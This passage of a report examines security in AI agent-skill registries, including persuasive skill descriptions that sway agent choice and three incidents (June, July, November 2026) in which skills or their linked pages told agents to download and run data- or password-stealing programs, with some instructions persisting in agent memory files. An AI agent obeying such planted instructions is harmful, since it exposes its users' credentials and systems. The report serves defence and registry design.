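A registry can verify some claims, such as the date of the last release or who controls the publisher's account, but not that a skill is the best of its kind. An instruction to choose a particular skill is neither true nor false and doesn't help anyone compare skills, so a registry could ban such instructions without losing useful information.

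Accurate descriptions of a skill's functions are much harder to police. Wang and colleagues added only tasks and technical features that fitted the skill. Seven human reviewers blocked these combinations of prompt and description in 2.9% of their judgements, compared with 91.4% when the text openly told the agent which skill to choose. Each text looked like an ordinary request or product description, so the reviewers had little reason to object.

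### Remedies and what they cost

A registry could replace free-form descriptions with standard fields, such as which calendar services a skill supports and how many people it can invite. Wang found that fields without promotional text raised GPT-5.4-nano's correct choices on numerical limits from 49% to 88%. For GPT-5.4-mini, removing the promotional text helped, but changing the format did not. Publishers would have to fill in the fields, and the registry would have to check them for false information. Many publishers already provide too little information. Lee and colleagues cite a sample of public skills on GitHub in which 26.4% lacked a description that would help an agent decide when to load them.

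Another option is to hide claims that the registry hasn't verified. Badhe and Tiwari cleaned the descriptions before the agent saw them, which cut the success rate of fake recommendations from 45.64% to 8.72% and of misleading descriptions from 27.27% to zero. But they counted only how often the agent chose a hostile skill, so their test doesn't show whether cleaning also removed details that would have helped the agent choose better. The agent's host would also have to clean installed skills, because a registry that edits its search results leaves the description in SKILL.md unchanged.

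Warning an agent about commercial listings in general seems less reliable than labelling the promoted tool as sponsored. In Wang's exploratory test, the warning affected only Claude, whose choices of the promoted tool fell by 12 points. The label reduced such choices by 26 to 34 points in four of five models, but a registry can label only the promotions it knows about.

Blankenstein and colleagues suggest identifying the suitable tools and then picking one at random. This removes the advantage of persuasive wording among the tools judged suitable. But it ignores differences in quality and, like a random search order, rewards publishers who upload copies of their tools.

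Choosing by tested performance would reward skills that work, but the results can depend on the model and host program. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 87 tasks with and without skills, using three models in each of three host programs. The skills raised the overall success rate in all nine combinations of model and host program, by 4.6 to 19.5 percentage points. But on 32 of the tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. On an exam-timetabling task in Codex, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in all three runs without skills and ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time with the same skills.

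A registry would therefore need a separate score for each combination, which would be expensive. Testing a skill on one task three times in each of nine combinations would take 27 runs, or about 1.8 million runs for the 68,096 skills on ClawHub in July. Testing only popular skills, or a few candidates for an important task, may make more sense. Safety would still need separate tests.

Cheng and colleagues tried a method that chooses a skill without trial runs. A language model compared the steps a task requires with the steps each skill supports, and they used this comparison to reorder five relevant marketplace skills for each of 23 tasks. The new first choices succeeded 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points more often than the old ones, which is only three or four extra successes in 69 runs for each combination. The method still relies on text the publisher wrote.

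Human approval works best at installation, when a person can check the publisher, the verdict and the requested access before the skill enters the agent's context. Approval slows the agent down, however, and a person who reads only the description may be as easily persuaded as the agent. Approving every skill each time it loads would be tedious, and people would probably start approving without reading. For an important task, the user can instead name the skill the agent must load. This prevents a rival skill's description from influencing the choice, but the user has to know which skill is suitable.

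## Updates, removal and responsibility after approval

A person or agent who installs a skill approves the files that exist at that moment. The publisher can later release an update, hand the skill to someone else or change a web page that the agent reads when following the skill. If the skill turns out to be malicious, the registry can remove it, but copies may remain in other repositories and on users' disks.

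### What an approval covers

Suppose a scanner checks version 1.4 of calendar-helper on 1 October and finds nothing wrong. The verdict applies only to the files it read that day, and those files may have changed by the time an agent uses them. Security engineers call this weakness "time of check to time of use". To know whether an old verdict still applies, a user has to confirm that the files are identical to the ones scanned.

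A version label, such as "1.4" or "latest", names one state of the skill. On ClawHub, the files behind a version number cannot change, but "latest" can point to each new release. In a GitHub repository, the publisher can move even a numbered label to different files.

A Git commit is a saved state of a whole repository. Git computes its identifier from the files and their history, so changing a file produces a different identifier. A content hash is an identifier computed only from selected files, and skills.sh publishes one for the files in each skill's folder. If a publisher edits a program elsewhere in the repository, the commit identifier changes but the folder's hash stays the same, even if the skill's instructions include running that program.

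These identifiers help only if the verdict includes one. The audit records from skills.sh have a date and a result but no hash, so a program has to guess from the date whether an audit covers the current files. OpenClaw explained in May that a skill's moderation status on ClawHub comes from its latest version, so a program that asks about an older version must check whether the status applies to that version.

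Calendar-helper could become harmful through an ordinary update. If version 1.5 tells the agent to copy every invitation to another address, anyone who follows "latest" gets that instruction, while users who pinned version 1.4 keep the old files. Few people who update thirty skills at once will read all the changes, and NHI Mgmt Group, summarising research by Orca Security, lists "blind bulk updates" among the weaknesses of skill marketplaces.

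The publisher could also transfer calendar-helper to a new owner, which ClawHub completes when the recipient accepts. If the files don't change, a scanner has nothing new to find, even though a different person now writes the updates. An owner can also merge one skill into another, which hides the old listing and redirects its name to the other skill. On skills.sh, anyone who takes over the GitHub account that hosts a skill also controls the skill.

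Finally, calendar-helper might fetch its list of holidays from a website. Whoever controls the site could replace the list with instructions for the agent without changing the skill's version, commit or hash. According to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, Anthropic's documentation warns that linked content can change after someone has vetted a skill.

### The June test: a link that changed after review

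On 22 June 2026, the security company AIR (also known as Air Security) published an account of how it had used this method in the skill it advertised on Instagram. AIR presented the skill, called brand-landingpage, as a way to design a web page with Google's Stitch tool. The skill instructed agents to install the Stitch software by following documentation at an address AIR controlled. At first, that address led to Google's genuine documentation (The Hacker News, 2026).

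The repository that accepted the skill had about 36,000 GitHub stars. AIR aimed its advertisement at marketers, salespeople and designers. Once people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page the skill linked to with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

AIR claims to have reached about 26,000 agents, a number it worked out from the addresses it received. Nobody has confirmed the figure, and AIR used its report to promote its own skill marketplace. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* repeats the number, but Sequoia is an investor in AIR. The 36,000 stars were for the whole repository of 156 skills, so they don't show that people liked this one.

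The skill's file was still in the repository on 23 September, and other people have been able to check the method. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found no malicious code in the file. It instructed the agent to rely on the linked documentation, install whatever was missing and not trouble the user with the details. A legitimate guide to new software might include the same instructions. Only the documentation's address was wrong, and few users would know the right one from memory.

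The scanner's own records also support AIR's account. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026) audits another publisher's skill with the same name as AIR's test skill. It passed that skill on 23 April and described AIR's address as the vendor's own. A second audit, also titled *brand-landingpage* (2026), passed AIR's test skill on 2 May. The first audit had therefore already misidentified the link's owner, and checking who owned it could have exposed the skill before the page changed.

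ClawHub's reviewer was more cautious about a similar skill. It rated a landing-page skill for Stitch suspicious because the skill expected a key and software that its metadata did not declare (ClawHub, *Brand Frontend*, 2026). That skill has no known connection to AIR's test.

### The July attack: cloned skills that became malicious

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a real attack. On 2 July, an attacker copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to an account with a nearly identical name. By 5 July, people had begun installing the copied skills through skills.sh, and the files were still identical to the originals.

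On 11 July, the attacker added a setup guide in seven places in the repository, with instructions for agents to fetch and run a program that stole passwords and keys. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks and referred the agent to the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Progressive disclosure, which normally saves tokens, thus kept the harmful step out of the file a reviewer would probably open first.

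The attacker had already added malicious code to Paperclip's server program on 6 July. That program was outside the skill folders, so a hash of a skill's files would not have changed.

The skills were trending on 11 July and again later in the month. Zenity noticed them late on 1 August and reported them to Vercel and to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Both companies removed them within 12 hours, but the malicious guide had been available for about 22 days. The same attacker put two packages on PyPI in July. Outsiders identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The comparison is not exact, because the packages contained malicious code and the skills relied on written instructions.

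Vercel has described a process in which a change to a skill's files triggers a new review, and suspicious skills disappear from the rankings. If that process was running in July, it either failed to review the changed skills or found nothing suspicious in them.

The family's install counts on skills.sh totaled more than 1.7 million. Zenity stresses that this is not a number of users and that it doesn't know how many people were affected. Several skills had counts near 300,000, so if people usually installed the whole family together, about 300,000 installations of the set could have produced the total. The number of people would be lower still if some installed the set more than once, and the total also includes installations from before the skills became malicious.

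Zenity's account has some outside support. Archived pages show the skills trending, and other researchers reported the PyPI packages. Zenity also ran the skills and watched the program collect credentials. This evidence doesn't show how many real users lost data.

### The November report: copies that outlived the original

On 26 November, AIR reported that an attacker had been publishing "improved" versions of popular coding-agent skills since July. These kept the original functions but added a hidden Windows program that could download password-stealing software. The attacker's GitHub account had since disappeared, but 413 copies of its repositories were still online, according to Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe*.

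AIR counted 487 public repositories that contained the malicious files. IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) gives a breakdown.

| Kind of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Surviving copies of the malicious skills | 413 |
| Repositories linked to a fake computer version of the game GTA VI | 51 |
| Legitimate repositories that the attacker had broken into | 20 |
| Fake AI desktop apps | 3 |
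| Total | 487 |

About 15% of the repositories therefore had nothing to do with copied skills. Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026) points out that the total also doesn't measure infected computers or victims. One repository may have had many users and another none. Automated accounts made 50 copies of the fake game in seven minutes. Five of the malicious skill repositories had 2,482 stars between them, but AIR thinks the attacker probably bought the stars.

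On 29 November, three days after AIR's report, skills.sh still listed one fake skill with passing audits from Gen, Socket and Snyk. Trail of Bits had bypassed all three scanners in June. Unlike the skills in the June and July cases, these fakes came with a malicious program, so the problem was failed review and removal rather than a later change to a clean skill.

The news reports repeat AIR's figures without independently confirming them. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) adds that the malware-tracking project abuse.ch also lists this program, which supports AIR's claim that the malware exists but not its count of repositories.

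### Withdrawing a version, removing a skill and banning a publisher

A registry can block one bad release, all versions of a skill or everything from a publisher.

| Action | What it stops | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a version | New downloads of that release | Earlier safe versions and installed copies |
| Removing a skill | Discovery and installation of every version | The publisher's other skills, copies elsewhere and installed copies |
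| Banning a publisher | New releases from that account and, on ClawHub, access to its existing skills | Other accounts, copies elsewhere and installed copies |

According to OpenClaw's documentation from May, a logged-in ClawHub user can report a skill, give a reason and name the affected version. A moderator then confirms or dismisses the report, writes a note explaining the decision and can hide the skill in the same step.

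Publishers can appeal if ClawHub hides, removes or flags their skill, but each skill can have only one open appeal. Moderators must write a note when they accept or reject an appeal, and can restore the skill if they accept it.

Moderators can act more precisely on plugins, by targeting individual releases. They can quarantine a release while they investigate, revoke one that ClawHub previously trusted, or approve one after a manual review. Quarantine and revocation block downloads of that release without removing the whole plugin.

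Banning a publisher has much broader effects, because ClawHub deletes all the skills the account owns. If an administrator later lifts the ban, ClawHub restores the eligible ones. A ban makes sense against someone who has published hundreds of malicious skills, but it is a poor response to a single bad release from an honest publisher whose password was stolen.

In the November case, the attacker used a developer's stolen access token to add malware to 20 legitimate repositories, one of which had 3,300 stars. Deleting the developer's account would have removed years of legitimate work along with the malware. GitHub could stop the attack with less harm by cancelling the token, removing the malicious changes and keeping the earlier versions available.

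### Wrongful removal and false reports

Removing a skill by mistake also hurts the people who rely on it. If a company uses calendar-helper to arrange interviews and ClawHub hides it because of a false alarm, existing copies still work, but new staff can't install it. The publisher may be unable to distribute a security fix until a moderator decides the appeal. ClawHub rates so many skills suspicious that appeals from even a small share of publishers could keep moderators busy for a long time.

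Malicious users can also exploit the reporting system. Under ClawHub's February rule, which hid a skill once more than three people had reported it, a competitor with four accounts could have hidden a rival's skill. Limiting how many reports each user can have open would help, but not if a report stopped counting toward the limit once the registry hid the skill, because the same four accounts could then keep hiding one skill after another.

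By May, OpenClaw stated that reporting a plugin did not automatically hide it or block downloads. For skills, its documentation described a queue for moderators. Human review prevents the simplest abuse, but a malicious skill stays available while it waits for review. A registry could automatically hide a skill that has both several reports and a scanner warning, and send other reports to a moderator.

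### Copies already installed

Blocking a release, removing a skill or banning a publisher doesn't delete the copies on users' disks. After Vercel and Microsoft removed the July skills, Zenity warned that earlier users had to delete them manually, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

Deleting a malicious skill's folder may not be enough. Some agents keep a memory file that they read in later sessions, and the skill can write instructions there. According to ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy*, those instructions may survive the skill's removal, so people who clean up after an attack need to inspect the memory file as well.

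If a skill has run a malicious program, the user should treat the whole computer as compromised. AIR advises victims of the November campaign to reinstall the system and then change every password and key from a clean device. Someone who installed a malicious skill but never triggered the program may need to do less, though it can be hard to be sure that nothing ran.

### What other safeguards would have changed

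The table shows what six safeguards could have done in the three cases.

| Safeguard | June: changed link | July: changed clone | November: surviving copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned hash | No effect, because the skill's files did not change | Protection from the malicious update for people who had installed the clean files | Protection for users who had pinned clean versions of the hijacked repositories |
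| Repeat scan | Useful only if the scanner also read the linked page | A chance to detect the new setup guide | Useful once scanners could recognise the program |
| Waiting period | No effect on the linked page | Time to examine the changed files | Little effect on copies that were months old |
| Signed statement of origin | No warning about the wrong link | Evidence that the skills did not come from Paperclip | Evidence that the fakes did not come from the original authors |
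| Public log | No record of the linked page | A lasting record of when the files changed | A way to find identical copies |
| Notice to installers | Faster clean-up | Faster clean-up | Faster clean-up |

Pinning a hash is an easy and reliable way to keep the files one has reviewed. skills.sh, ClawHub and the draft convention led by Cloudflare already use content hashes. But a pinned skill receives no security fixes until someone approves a new hash. To block the June attack, AIR's victims would also have needed a hash of the linked page, and their agents would then have rejected the page after every legitimate edit.

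ClawHub began repeat scans early. When OpenClaw announced its partnership with VirusTotal in February, it promised to rescan all active skills daily, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. Rescanning helps when a scanner has learned to recognise a new attack, but it did not catch the padded file that JFrog disclosed in March, which VirusTotal still rated clean in May. A scanner that follows links could have caught AIR's second page, but an attacker can show scanners a harmless page and agents a different one.

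Some package managers now wait 24 to 72 hours before installing a new version. A one-day wait would have given outsiders enough time to identify both malicious PyPI packages. It would have helped with the July skills only if someone had examined them promptly, because Zenity found them after three weeks. Fixed waiting periods are still uncommon for skills. A registry that holds a release only until its own scans finish may not give outside researchers time to examine it. Waiting also delays urgent fixes, and if a registry exempts them, attackers will claim the exemption.

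A signed statement of origin links a release to the repository and commit it came from. npm and PyPI support such statements for packages. ClawHub can record the source repository and commit itself, which provides some of the same information but without the publisher's signature. In July, information about origin could have exposed the copied account if users or their agents knew Paperclip's real one. It would help much less against stolen credentials, because the malicious changes to the 20 repositories came through the developer's own account.

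Registries could also act on copies without needing a signature. skills.sh can already mark a skill as a copy of another, and the July skills were exact copies when they first appeared. Excluding marked copies from the trending list would have denied the attacker that publicity, with little effect on most honest publishers.

A public log would let anyone check which files a registry offered on a given date. The Go programming language has one for its packages, designed so that users can detect changes to old entries. Such logs are rare for skills. ClawHub keeps an audit log of each moderation decision on a plugin, but this is not a public record of every release. Zenity was able to reconstruct the July attack from the repository's history, which researchers might have lost if GitHub had removed the repository sooner.

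A registry can notify the people who installed a skill only if it knows who they are. ClawHub could contact some users because it records installations by logged-in accounts. skills.sh keeps no such record, so Vercel can't tell people that they have installed malware. An agent could solve this by checking its installed skills against the registry's current verdicts each time it starts. ClawHub already has a call for checking verdicts in bulk, so most users would need only one request.

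The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published its *Principles for Package Repository Security* in 2024. The document sets out levels from 0 to 3 for a registry's authentication, authorisation, general capabilities and command-line tools. The basic level includes a way for researchers to report vulnerabilities, and the highest includes support for build provenance, which is evidence of how a package was built and from what source. These are sensible goals for skill registries too, but a registry could meet them all and still list the June skill, because the danger was in a page outside the package. The *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10*, a community list of controls, is specific to skills, but registries don't have to follow it.

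### Who answers for what

Each party should be responsible for what it controls, because it cannot fix anything else. Publishers control a skill's files and choose its links, so they should be responsible for both. They also need to protect their accounts and keep any web domains that their skills depend on. If a publisher lets a domain expire, a stranger can register it and change what every installed copy of the skill reads from it.

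A registry that only indexes files can't delete them from someone else's repository. But Vercel controls its listings and trending list, and it promoted the July skills to users while they were malicious. It should be responsible for what it promotes, for verdicts that don't identify the exact files and for how quickly it responds to reports. It responded quickly to Zenity, but it was still listing the fake skill three days after AIR's November report, which is harder to defend unless nobody had told Vercel about it.

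Scanner companies should answer for what their verdicts claim. No scanner can detect on 2 May what a page will contain in June, but Gen could have checked who owned the linked address before describing it as the vendor's own. If a scanner doesn't read linked pages, the company should disclose that in the verdict so that users don't assume a pass covers them.

The agent's maker can intervene when the agent opens the changed page, which registries and scanners cannot do, because its software is running at that moment. It could refuse skill files that no longer match the approved hash, or ask the user before running a program that a fetched page recommends. Asking would have given users a chance to stop both the June and July attacks, but it might not have prevented many installations, since someone who has just requested a page made with Stitch would probably agree to install it.

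Organisations decide which skills their staff can use and what their agents can reach. The Hacker News advises them to find the skills already in use, route new ones through a single source and check them again whenever something changes. A company with security staff can do this, but the people who saw AIR's advertisement were marketers, salespeople and designers, some of whom probably had no security staff to help them. Hoppe advises people to write their own skills. That removes the unknown publisher but gives up most of the benefit of a registry, and it doesn't protect someone whose skill fetches a page that a stranger controls.
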